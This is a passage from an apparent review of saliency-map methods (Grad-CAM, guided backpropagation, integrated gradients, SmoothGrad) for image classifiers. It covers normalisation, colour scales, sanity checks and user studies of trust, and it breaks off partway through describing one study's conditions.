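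Another variant used the absolute value of each gradient and reduced the error to 58.19 percent. Selvaraju and colleagues didn't adopt it, partly because the maps looked a bit worse. They also proposed reversing the sign of the gradients to produce a second map, which shows regions whose removal would make the network more confident. Printing the two maps side by side would restore much of what step 4 removes.

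### A new scale for every image

Programs usually stretch each map to fill the whole colour range. The code in AiTLAS, a library for analysing satellite images, subtracts the map's minimum and divides by its maximum, so every map peaks at 1. If one map originally peaked at 2 and another at 10, the peaks differ by (10 − 2)/2 = 400 percent in the data but look the same on the page, so the lie factor between the two images is 0. Tufte's fourth principle, which recommends adjusting money for inflation, applies here too, because the same colour can stand for different values in different maps, just as a dollar's value changes during inflation.

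Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which the group took as a sign of robustness. That may be fair, since Grad-CAM explains the score before the network converts scores into probabilities, and the dog's score could have stayed fairly high while the airliner's rose far above it. But someone shown only the boxer map could not tell that the network gave "boxer" a probability of almost zero.

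The height of a map's peak is useful information, and it is lost if every map peaks at 1. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues used the height to decide whether an object was in the picture, rejecting a label when the map's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM got 70.58 percent of cases right, against 60.30 percent for a rival method.

Subtracting the minimum can also distort a map that still has negative values. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found this problem in class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. If a map runs from −0.1 to 0.4, a cell with a value of zero becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after rescaling. If a single very negative cell lowers the minimum to −1.6, the same zero becomes 1.6/2.0 = 0.8, and almost the whole picture appears bright.

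As a remedy, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends dividing every map in a set by the same number, the 99th percentile of all their values, so that a weak map looks weak. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which draws maps of where a network detects a chosen concept, provides some evidence that the choice of scaling matters. It compared 200 images with an added tag and 200 without one. Scaling each map separately could look competitive on the images with the tag, but it substantially raised the activation shown on the images without it.

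### Rainbow colours and no key

*Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, the official example for the popular neural network library Keras, colours its map with jet, a rainbow scale that runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red. AiTLAS also uses jet by default. The video-recognition code in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils* instead defaults to viridis, which gets steadily lighter from purple to yellow.

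A heatmap with no colour key breaks Tufte's rule on labels and leaves viewers to assume that red means important, which isn't always true. In the opening figure of *Grad-CAM*, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks it in the panels made by covering up parts of the image. The caption explains the switch, but viewers won't see it if someone copies only the figure into a slide.

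The usual objection to rainbow scales is that their colours have no obvious order. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) notes that yellow lies inside the scale but is lighter than the colours on either side, and that cyan is slightly lighter than green. The lightest band on a jet heatmap may therefore be a ring around the peak. *A Testing Environment for Continuous Colormaps* (2020) cites a warning that rainbow maps of temperature badly confuse people with impaired colour vision. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites a medical study in which perceptually even colour scales led to substantially fewer errors in detecting narrowed arteries.

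Other experiments have favoured rainbow scales. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people looked at four coloured data maps and picked the odd one out. They did best with a rainbow scale and worst with an even scale of blues. In a second study, people did best with the rainbow when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, but with the blues when it differed in a small local feature. Reda and colleagues think the rainbow's bands of colour act as extra landmarks, much as the bins of a histogram do.

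*The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) calculated how precisely an ideal reader could recover values by matching colours to a key. A garish many-coloured scale did best among those that keep values in order. An even grey scale did poorly because neighbouring shades of grey are hard to tell apart.

Neither side of this dispute settles much about Grad-CAM. The calculation assumes a key, which heatmaps often lack. Even a printed key would not match the overlay exactly, because the Keras code adds the colours to the photograph at a strength of 0.4, which makes the same score look different over white fur and black fur. The code also colours the small grid before enlarging it, so blending a red cell into a blue one can produce purples that aren't on the scale.

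The best argument for rainbow scales also seems to concern different data. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) reports that Reda's earlier work recommended them for reading values from maps with a lot of fine variation, and an enlarged 7 by 7 grid has almost none. A person looking at a heatmap usually wants to know where the hot spot is and where it ends. This is closer to the local task that favoured the blue scales. A steadily lightening scale is probably the better default, but this evidence can't show that switching to it would change what people conclude about a network.

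### How viewers judge a match

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested Grad-CAM maps computed with ResNet-50 on 90 people, a mixture of students and online participants. Thirty saw heatmaps, thirty saw contours (lines joining points of equal value) and thirty saw binary masks, which show every pixel above a threshold and hide the rest. The heatmaps used a scale that brightened from dark red to yellow, so the study provides no evidence on the dispute over rainbow colour scales.

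Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph with one object outlined and nine versions of the same saliency map drawn with different settings, such as different thresholds for a mask. The participant selected every version that captured the object faithfully, and could select none.

People were more tolerant of maps that overshot the object than of maps that undershot it. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map overshot and 2.41 when it undershot. Zhao and colleagues classed a map as overshooting when its bright region covered at least three-quarters of the object but at least three-quarters of that region lay outside the object.

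The instructions may account for some of this. Viewers had to judge whether the bright region covered the object, stayed within it, and covered its most characteristic parts. A map that extends past the object usually meets two of those criteria. The result is still a problem for Grad-CAM, because its coarse grid and smooth blending tend to spread colour past the edges of small objects, and viewers seem inclined to overlook this.

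The type of drawing made little difference when the map and the object barely overlapped. As the overlap increased, people accepted more versions of the heatmaps and contours than of the masks. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the bright region and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. With each increase of 0.1 in overlap, people accepted about 0.80 more versions for heatmaps, 0.85 for contours and 0.44 for masks. This is probably because people can discount a dim patch in a heatmap, whereas a mask either shows it at full strength or hides it. With a polar bear, one viewer of the heatmaps seemed to overlook faint colour around the animal and a dark gap at its waist, and accepted six versions, while a viewer of the masks accepted three.

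This is good evidence that viewers use the gradations in a heatmap. For Grad-CAM, many of those gradations come from step 5. The task was narrow, though, and nobody in the study had to say what the network had used or what it would predict.

### Why a match is not evidence about the network

A person drew the outline around the bear. If the map agrees with the outline, the bright region is where a person would look, but this shows that the network used that region only if we already know the map is faithful. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object would match the outline well without using the network at all, much as the edge detector traced handwritten digits while the network was using a corner of the image. Conversely, if a network recognises polar bears by the snow, a faithful map should highlight the snow and will score badly.

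One of the best uses of Grad-CAM depended on a mismatch of this kind. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and accuracy on a more balanced test set was only 82 percent. The maps were bright over faces and hair rather than the white coat or stethoscope one would hope for. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the group added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent. Balancing the pictures would probably have helped whatever the maps looked like, so the improvement doesn't prove that the maps were right. But they suggested a specific fault that the group could check, even though they would have scored badly for overlap with the coat and stethoscope.

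Testing faithfulness requires changing the network or its input. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and measured how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and the Grad-CAM values was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order. This is a weak correlation, though higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that produces much sharper-looking maps. Grad-CAM maps also change when researchers scramble a network's weights, so they depend on what the network has learned.

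### Scoring larger models by overlap

Researchers still use overlap as a score. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (May 2026) asked whether bigger networks give better saliency maps. They compared 11 models on three sets of images, using five methods that included Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. They defined an explanation's quality as its agreement with a mask marking the animal or the diseased area.

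For a mask of 700 pixels, their main score is the fraction of the saliency map's 700 highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask. The largest model in a family came top in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48.

Choosing pixels at random would on average score the mask's share of the image, which gives a useful yardstick for the Grad-CAM results:

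| Images | Expected score at random | Grad-CAM scores across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.313 to 0.458 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.349 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.024 |

The collapsed-lung scores are about what random pixels would get, although the networks ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without it 77 to 87 percent of the time. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may be relying on something outside the marked area. They may well be right, but the saliency methods could be at fault instead, as with the dark haemorrhage in the retinal photograph. Cedro and Chlebus also acknowledge that the marked area may leave out clinically relevant context, and that very small masks make the score sensitive to small errors of position.

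The second problem is severe for Grad-CAM. A single cell of a ResNet's final grid covers 1,024 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, more than the 709 pixels of the average collapsed-lung mask.

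## Guided backpropagation: clear pictures that ignore what the network learned

Unlike Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation produces maps sharp enough to trace the outline of a cat, but much of their detail comes from the photograph and would appear even if the network had learned nothing.

### One extra condition at every ReLU

Many classifiers include a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is active if its input to the ReLU is positive. At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation keeps the gradient of every active unit and sets the gradient of every inactive unit to zero, because a tiny change to an inactive unit's input doesn't affect anything after it.

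Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero. If $R$ is the gradient arriving at a unit and $f$ is the unit's activation, the two rules are

$$R_{\text{plain}} = \mathbf{1}_{f>0}\,R, \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}_{f>0}\,\mathbf{1}_{R>0}\,R$$

where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here is what happens to four units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
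|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| Active? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Plain result | 3 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Guided result | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain results are the real slopes of the class score. If the inputs to all four units rise by the same tiny amount, the score changes by 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 times that amount. The guided results suggest that it would rise by 3 times that amount.

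Grad-CAM also discards negative values, but only from its final grid, so a researcher can still display them. Guided backpropagation discards them at every ReLU on the way back to the image and computes each later step from what remains, so changing the picture's colours cannot recover them.

### How the photograph gets into the map

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed guided backpropagation in an untrained network whose weights are random numbers centred on zero. The network slides a set of small filters across the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get a score for each class. They proved that with enough filters, the guided map approximates the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

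To see why, take one patch of the image, $\mathbf{y}$, and one filter, $\mathbf{w}$. The filter is active only if $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} > 0$, which means that it resembles the patch at least slightly. If we average many random filters that meet this condition, their differences from the patch cancel out and a faint copy of the patch remains. Backpropagation multiplies each filter by its weight $V$ in the final layer before adding them up. In a plain gradient $V$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the copies cancel as well and only noise is left. Guided backpropagation removes every filter with a negative $V$, and the copies add up. If the random weights have standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter is

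$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]\;\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\,\mathbf{1}_{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}>0}] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

which is the patch rescaled to a fixed length.

This works with a realistic number of filters because the patches are small. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When they connected every unit to the whole image instead, 70,000 units reproduced the image less accurately than 64 filters had.

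Training changes the result somewhat. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so a patch of plain background activates few of them and does not appear in the map. The map becomes a partial copy of the photograph, showing the outlines and textures that a person would also pick out.

A guided backpropagation map depends very little on the class. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 photographs, drew maps from VGG-16 for two randomly chosen classes per photograph and measured how far the two maps differed. Plain gradient maps differed much more than guided ones. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the plain gradient map changed a lot but the guided map hardly changed. Randomising VGG-16's final layers while keeping its trained filters also made almost no difference to the guided map. The map therefore reflects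 some of what the network learned, namely which patches its filters respond to, but shows almost nothing about why the network chose one label over another.

### SmoothGrad: a cleaner map from real slopes

A clean map isn't always a sign of trouble. SmoothGrad also removes the speckle from a gradient map, but it leaves the gradient rule alone. Software makes $N$ copies of the photograph, adds different random noise $g_i$ to each, computes a map $E$ for every copy and averages them:

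$$E_{\text{sg}}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(\mathbf{x} + g_i)$$

If a pixel's slope is 5, −3, 4 and −2 in four noisy copies of the photograph, its score is the average, 1. Every number in the average is a real slope. With enough copies, the result approaches the gradient of the network's average score over noisy versions of the photograph. This differs slightly from the original gradient, so the picture's label should state the number of copies and the amount of noise. Smoothing can't repair a faulty method such as guided backpropagation, where it averages many partial copies of the photograph.

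*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares SmoothGrad with plain gradients on ViT-B/16, a classifier that processes an image as a grid of patches. Averaging gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image raised the share of attribution inside the object from 0.41 to 0.52. More importantly, removing the highest-scoring pixels in the smoothed map lowered the network's output faster, so that map was a better guide to what the network depended on. The smoothed map took about 50 times as long to compute.

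### Maps from scrambled networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made guided backpropagation a well-known cautionary example. The paper proposed two tests, each comparing a map from the trained network with one from a network that lacks the relevant knowledge. If the maps look the same, the method fails the test, and its map can't be evidence of that knowledge. Passing proves much less, because a map can change with the network and still be wrong.

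One test replaces trained weights with random ones, which Adebayo and colleagues did in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first and then worked down through the network, keeping the earlier layers they had reached randomised. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on photographs. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on. They also ran the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

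In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training pictures. It could do this only by memorising the training examples, and its accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that a map that stayed the same after someone assigned random diagnoses to CT scans would not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

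They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map

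On all four measures, a gradient map compared with random noise scored about zero.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation maps did not visibly change even when every layer was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to make it sharper. For example, the guided map from a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

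The result was less stark with shuffled labels. The guided maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of each digit, and someone who saw only those maps could easily have found them plausible. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up.

Adebayo and colleagues did not set a cut-off score for passing, and their measures sometimes gave conflicting results. They concluded that Grad-CAM passed and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, but Grad-CAM's SSIM score on Inception v3 was about as high as theirs. SSIM may be a poor measure for maps as smooth as Grad-CAM's, a problem that came up again in later work.

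### An edge detector that looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image without any training or access to the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that several maps looked very similar to it. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches, and their maps also changed least in the randomisation tests.

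This makes it hard to judge a map by eye. The edges of a bird are mostly where the bird is, so an edge detector appears to find the evidence for "bird". A viewer who already knows the right answer is likely to accept the detector's output as an explanation.

Convolutional networks can produce edges even in a plain gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one filter of 3 by 3 weights, a ReLU and a sum over the image. Each pixel feeds into nine neighbouring units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that link it to the active ones. Across a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The outline therefore appears in the map whether or not the filter has learned anything.

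In Tufte's terms, the edges are design variation, because they would appear whatever the network had learned. They are harder to recognise as design than a decorative border, because they follow the subject of the picture.

### Integrated gradients and the missing sign

Integrated gradients gave a more complicated result. In the map for one photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but that of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

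With a black reference, the formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's brightness, so the bird's shape remains visible whatever the slopes are. Randomising the weights changes which pixels count for the class and which count against it, but plotting absolute values hides that change.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), the inventors of integrated gradients, had already raised this objection to an earlier version of the work. That version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. In *A Note about*, a short reply named after the paper it answers, Sundararajan and Taly looked only at integrated gradients on handwritten digits. They attributed the similarity to the missing signs and the black background.

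Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black reference, they all score exactly zero in both maps, so they tie for last place in both rankings. These ties alone produce a very high rank correlation, about 0.98 if 80 percent of the pixels are tied and the other scores are positive and unrelated between the maps.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute scores fell to about 0.4. Most of that still came from the formula, since multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

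They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. Parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomised the network, and whole strokes broke into fragments. The scores also added up to almost zero once the weights were random, but the maps didn't show this because the software had stretched each one to the full range of brightness. Printing the total beside each map, as Sundararajan and Taly did, is an easy way to show the difference.

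The two groups largely agree about the numbers but differ over how much a better drawing would help. Adebayo and colleagues also used separate colours in some of their maps, and thought that an analyst could still mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine one, because the digit's shape remained so clear. Neither group tested this on viewers. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that someone should, and said explicitly that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy. Still, integrated gradients produces signed scores that a map can show, so this part of its failure is display distortion, whereas guided backpropagation loses the information before the map is drawn.

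### When a good map should stay the same

Later critics accepted that a map ought to depend on the network, but found several other reasons why a method might pass or fail.

The most damaging criticism is that noise passes the randomisation test easily. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that SSIM depends on how two maps vary together. Two patches of independent noise do not vary together, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would score almost perfectly. Plain gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, so part of their good result may not reflect faithfulness.

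Cascading randomisation also leaves the lower layers trained until the last stages. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two groups of units of the same size feed into a unit with random weights, and one group's activations are at least five times as large as the other's. Binder and colleagues proved that the weaker group has at most about a 6 percent chance of pushing the unit up more than the stronger group does.

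Randomising one layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34 has connections that copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer that such a connection bypassed, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. If the output barely changes, a faithful map should barely change either. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test is useful as a pass or fail but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

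They looked into this because of a contradiction. On 1,000 photographs, they blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how fast the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. More recently, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) reported a similar advantage in *Hidden Monotonicity*. The highest-scoring pixel of a guided map from VGG-16 lay on the object in about 89 percent of photographs, compared with 80 percent for integrated gradients and 46 percent for random scores.

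These results are compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. Most of the photographs in such tests have one main object, and its edges and textures matter to the network whatever label one asks about. Blurring also removes mainly edges and textures, so tests that use it may favour a method that highlights them. A guided map can therefore show clearly where the object is and still be useless for finding out why the network called it a panda rather than a busby.

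Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the test. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps, and either can affect the result. If every image has a single object in the middle, for example, a trained and an untrained network might produce similar maps for different reasons. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, report that Yona and Greenfeld's modified test uses images with several objects or parts of objects, and that guided backpropagation passes it. Passing shows that training affects the map, as Nie and colleagues had also found, but not that the map is specific to a class.

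Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the original tests on three programs that locate objects in photographs, and concluded that the result depended more on the program than on the saliency method. One program, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation removes negative gradients only at ReLUs, so here it gives the same map as a plain gradient and passes. In another program, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The pattern shifted across the image as more weights became random, but SSIM remained high because the squares looked alike. Padmanabhan and colleagues used only 15 photographs and scored much of the change by eye, so the ranking of the programs is tentative, but the point about ReLUs follows directly from how guided backpropagation is defined.

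### A cosine of 0.963 between unrelated maps

The outcome can depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested a small classifier for medical images that divides each picture into 196 patches and produces its own map as part of its calculation. He compared 28 maps per method before and after randomising all the weights. The table gives three of his measures for four of the methods. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

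| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10 percent of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The patches that the built-in map ranked highest before and after overlapped by only 0.109, and two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 0.10. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the map would look almost unchanged, because the two versions scored 0.963 and exactly proportional maps score 1.

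The cosine is high because every value in the map is positive and the values are fairly even. Suppose two maps are completely unrelated, but in both the values typically vary by about a fifth of their average. Their cosine will be around

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.96$$

The maps' shared average accounts for nearly all of their cosine similarity. Stretching each heatmap to the full colour range hides this average, so two maps with a cosine similarity of 0.96 can look entirely different.

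The methods also rank differently depending on the measure. Of the four methods here, integrated gradients changed the most by cosine similarity and the least by overlap. Angelakis calls it the most clearly sensitive method on all his measures, but the overlap figures don't support that. With 28 maps per method, small differences in the table mean little.

The order of randomisation also matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 for the fourth layer when only that layer was randomised, but 0.02 and −0.18 in the two versions of the test that randomise layers cumulatively.

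*Playing the Network Backward* tries to avoid this problem by comparing the calculations behind two maps instead of the maps themselves. It treats a map as the sum of many paths running back through the network, and measures how differently two networks distribute weight among those paths. On ViT-B/16, the magnitudes in one map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after complete randomisation, but the path measure had already reached the level expected for random networks. The researchers conclude that projecting the calculation onto pixels hides the change. They still count the map as having failed, which is the right verdict for viewers because they see only the pixels.

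### A line-up for saliency maps

Statisticians have a similar test for charts, in which a viewer makes the comparison. In a line-up, which Wickham and colleagues described in 2010, a computer shuffles the data to destroy any real pattern and plots, say, 19 shuffled versions. It hides the plot of the real data among these null plots, and a viewer who hasn't seen the data picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern, the viewer has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right plot, so a correct choice is evidence that the pattern is real.

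Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on the same statistical idea, using maps from scrambled networks as the null plots. But they compared the maps in pairs, using similarity measures and their own judgement. A line-up would deal better with noise. Twenty maps of pure noise differ at almost every pixel, so they pass a similarity test, but a viewer could only guess which one came from the trained network and would be right 1 time in 20.

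The result would depend on the null plots. If these came from completely random networks, a viewer might well pick out the trained network's map, because guided backpropagation through a random network reproduces the whole photograph, while trained filters remove some of the background. The viewer would have detected only the effect of the filters, and most people want a saliency map to show much more. A test of whether the map explains the label should use maps of the same photograph for 19 other labels as the null plots. Judging by the results for VGG-16, a viewer would do little better than chance on that test.

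## What lay users and clinicians conclude from heatmaps

People who use heatmaps have to decide something about the network or its answer, whereas a viewer in a line-up only has to pick out one map. Experiments suggest that heatmaps change what people believe about how a network works, but make them only slightly better at predicting what the network will do. Heatmaps have helped people check labels for everyday objects and grade diseased eyes, but some have made people worse at checking dog breeds and grading healthy eyes.

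These experiments measure three outcomes. Trust is how readily someone accepts the network's answer. Prediction is how well they can anticipate its output. Task accuracy is how often they reach the right answer themselves, for example about a species or a diagnosis. A heatmap that raises trust without improving prediction or task accuracy does harm whenever the network is wrong.

### Trust, prediction and accuracy in one study

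Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured all three outcomes for Grad-CAM. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 experiments, and tested four kinds of visual explanation. On average, participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

In the trust experiment, participants saw photographs of birds with the Grad-CAM map for the network's answer, and rated how confident they were that the answer was right. In another experiment, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different species. They picked the map for the species they thought was correct and the map for the species they thought the network had chosen. The researchers left out the species names so that participants had to use the maps.

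| What participants did | Network right | Network wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the network's answer | 72.4% | 67.2% | 50% |
| Picked the map for the network's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |
| Picked the map for the true species | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |

Grad-CAM did fairly well on the prediction task. Even when the network was wrong, people could pick out its answer from four maps more than half the time, so the maps do carry information about the output. But in those cases the maps did not help people find the true species, which they identified about as often as they would have by guessing. The high accuracy when the network was right is less impressive than it looks, because the network's answer was then also the true species.

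People accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The gap was wider for photographs of everyday objects, where they accepted 70.8 percent of right answers and 55.2 percent of wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a network even when it is wrong. This goes further than the experiment allows, because there was no group without maps, and people might accept two-thirds of a computer's answers whatever it shows them. The researchers left out such a group because participants would have had nothing to judge without a species name or a map. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that fine-grained ratings of vague ideas are unreliable, though it mainly criticises a different kind of explanation.

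The results for BagNet are more worrying because they suggest that an accurate heatmap is not enough. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of a photograph separately for each label, adds up the scores and chooses the label with the highest total. Its heatmaps show these region scores directly, so no separate saliency method could misrepresent them. To predict its answer, participants only had to find the map with the most red and least blue. On birds, they predicted correctly 50.4 percent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading candidates looked too similar. Printing the four totals, as Tufte recommends for such a small set of numbers, would have given the answer immediately.

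Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a network without explanations to have 6.2 percent higher accuracy before they would prefer it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 percent higher accuracy for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Predicting the network on a new photograph

Choosing between maps is easier than predicting what a network will do with a photograph that has no map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gave this harder task to 64 people with technical backgrounds, who had to predict whether a version of VGG-16 would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs.

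Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels.

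Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, against 55.1 percent for those who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered yes every time would have scored 71 percent, although participants could not have known this.

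Most of the errors came from expecting too much of the network. Participants thought it would be right on 67.3 percent of these deliberately difficult photographs, but it was right on only 42.9 percent. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 percent of its correct detections but only 36.7 percent of the animals it missed. The maps were little use for the misses because they were nearly blank, since a map can show what supported a label but can't mark evidence that the network failed to find.

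The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that people think heatmaps show how a network works. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. When participants saw maps, 83.9 percent of the features they named were ones a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as its legs, tail or outline. Without maps, the figure was 54.6 percent, and participants mentioned the background or colours more often. The maps therefore affected what people believed about the network much more than how well they predicted its output.

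Those beliefs may have been partly right. But heatmaps can't highlight general properties of a photograph, such as contrast or lighting, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they may distract people from these properties. The maps had no measurable effect on participants' confidence in their predictions, which averaged "slightly confident" in every group.

### Do pictures persuade by themselves?

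That last result doesn't fit the popular idea that a scientific-looking picture is persuasive in itself. Much of the support for this idea came from *Seeing Is Believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), which reported that readers rated the scientific reasoning in an article about brain research higher when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on the persuasive effect of brain images but couldn't reproduce it. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* reports ten replication experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, the results showed that a brain image had little or no influence. The original finding is therefore poor support for the claim that heatmaps persuade people simply by looking scientific.

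Evidence about brain scans printed beside articles doesn't settle the matter for heatmaps, because a heatmap is more specific and is presented as showing why a particular network gave a particular answer. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people had to spot deceptive reviews with the help of a classifier. Highlighting words in the reviews increased people's trust in the classifier's predictions, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. The experiment used text rather than images, but it suggests that people may trust a network more when it comes with an explanation, without checking whether the explanation is any good.

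*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) provides similar evidence for images. It compared people who saw Grad-CAM maps with people who saw only the network's label and confidence score. Those who saw the maps tended to accept more of the labels. The researchers also used dog photographs they had altered to fool the network, where every label was wrong. People shown a heatmap or another visual explanation were more inclined to agree with these wrong labels.

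### Checking labels for everyday objects and for dogs

Nguyen and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy. Their 320 lay participants looked at a photograph with ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Each person judged 30 test photographs, either from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, or from a set of 120 dog breeds. There were five groups. One saw nothing more, and the others also saw one of the following:

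- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which finds the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest confidence
- a map of the most prominent object, from a separate program that had no access to the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label

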